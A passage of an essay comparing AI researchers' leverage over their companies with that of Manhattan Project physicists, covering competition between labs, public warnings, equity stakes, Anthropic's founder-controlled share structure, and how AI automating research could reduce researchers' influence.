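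Competition makes it harder for researchers to stop the technology itself. If a team at one company refuses to build something, another company may simply take over the work, as Google's staff found with Project Maven. The physicists faced the same problem once the government had a second weapons laboratory to turn to. *Notes on Dark Sun* suggests that the hydrogen bomb is a better parallel for AI than the first atomic bomb, because by 1950 the basic technology existed, a communist rival was trying to catch up, and computing power was a bottleneck. It is also a better parallel for scientists' leverage, because the second laboratory, at Livermore, opened soon afterward.

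Having several possible employers gives researchers more influence over their own company but less over the industry. They could overcome this weakness by acting together, as the signers of the July 2026 letter tried to do, but competition law could hinder them.

### Speaking in public

AI researchers are clearly freer to speak publicly than the Manhattan Project's scientists were. Szilárd's petition stayed secret for years, while Coxon could criticise both of his former employers online the day he left. Thompson reports that the news went to the top of the *Wall Street Journal*'s homepage and that dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad called for new safety rules. A Manhattan Project scientist who criticised the project publicly before Hiroshima would have risked prosecution.

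Publicity removes one cause of the physicists' failure. Groves could hold a petition for a week because he controlled the only lawful route to the President, but no AI company controls the route to Congress. Publicity does not guarantee influence over a decision, however, and Republican senators still blocked two AI safety bills that month. Companies also control the internal evidence that would make a warning convincing, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made employees more careful about sharing it.

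### Shares in the company

The physicists earned salaries and had no ownership stake in the bomb, while many AI researchers own shares or options worth more than most people earn in a lifetime. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their stock to investors at a $500 billion company valuation.

Researchers who own shares in their company may lose money if they persuade it to slow down. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Investors were about to buy some of the staff's shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. The Right to Warn letter, published seven months later, had 13 signers, who stood to gain no such reward. Loyalty to Altman and fear for the company probably also explain much of the difference, so it is only suggestive evidence that shares influenced the staff.

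Wealth also makes employees more independent once they have it in cash. Someone who has sold their shares can afford to resign, hire a lawyer or give to a political campaign, as several Anthropic employees have done. The danger is greatest before they sell, while the company can still threaten to take the equity back, as OpenAI did with Kokotajlo. A stock market listing should help dissenters somewhat, because they can sell without waiting for the company to arrange a buyer. For staff as a whole, I think shares weaken the case for restraint more than they strengthen it, since most people will still hold some when the question comes up.

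### Founders with both expertise and control

Oppenheimer understood the bomb but did not own Los Alamos, and Groves could have replaced him. Anthropic's founders, several of whom are AI researchers, are in a much stronger position. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) reports that, according to the company's October filing to go public, the seven founders hold one special share through a joint company. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board. A separate trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects those board members. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity and can do so without losing the vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days.

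Burja and Lerangis concluded from Szilárd's failure that only the people who make decisions can reliably affect them, and at Anthropic some of the scientists make the decisions. Anthropic's structure is also a partial answer to Tooze, because shareholders who dislike a delay in training a model cannot vote the founders out. But the company still has to raise money from investors, who may dislike the delay too.

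This gives scientists more power only if they are founders. An ordinary researcher at Anthropic has no more formal say than a physicist at the Met Lab had, and public shareholders cannot overrule the company either. Gibbons's objection to concentrated authority also applies to this arrangement, though a group of seven holds the authority instead of one executive. Controlling a company also does not guarantee control of the technology, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Defense Department.

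### A product in daily use

Scientists who wanted to prevent the atomic bombing of Japan had one decision to change, while OpenAI continually decides what to release to its users, which of their requests to refuse and when to withdraw a model. OpenAI reported in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

Researchers at AI labs benefit from how often the labs make decisions about models. If they lose an argument about one model, they can use evidence of what went wrong to win the argument about the next. Users and journalists collect some of that evidence. The Manhattan Project's physicists had to argue about the effects of a weapon that nobody had seen explode.

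Unlike the atomic bomb in 1945, AI is a product that customers rely on to do their jobs. Investors expect revenue from it, and a government may count on it for economic growth. These interests make it harder for researchers to argue that a company should stop making AI, even though widespread use makes it easier for them to change how it behaves. Widespread use also means that the harm may arrive gradually, without an event like the bombing of Hiroshima to settle the argument about what the technology can do.

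### When AI does the research

The physicists had leverage mainly because they were scarce. The same is true today of the most sought-after AI researchers, though they are also trying to build machines that can do their work.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) gives the best measurements of how far this has gone. METR estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the contributing AI Futures Project forecasters expected AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive by the end of 2027, barring a substantial, deliberate slowdown.

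The more it would cost a company to replace a researcher, the more leverage the researcher has in threatening to resign. If the company can replace researchers by renting more chips, they would have little leverage, which never happened to the physicists. Bradbury struggled to find theorists for the hydrogen bomb, but a laboratory director with enough capable AI systems would not.

The change could be gradual. While AI does most of the routine work, the few people who choose its projects and check its results may become more valuable. METR's measurements are most reliable where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to test whether a model can judge which research is worth doing or whether another model is safe. Companies might keep people for those jobs even after they could do without them elsewhere. Those people would see things that no other human at the company saw, so a warning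 from one of them would carry more weight, but fewer people could give one.

Founders would keep their control because it comes from votes, not from being hard to replace. A founder who now has to persuade several hundred researchers to carry out a plan might one day need to persuade only a handful. Groves, by contrast, had to put up with Szilárd, and he let Oppenheimer run an open laboratory inside a secret project, partly because he could not build the bomb without physicists.
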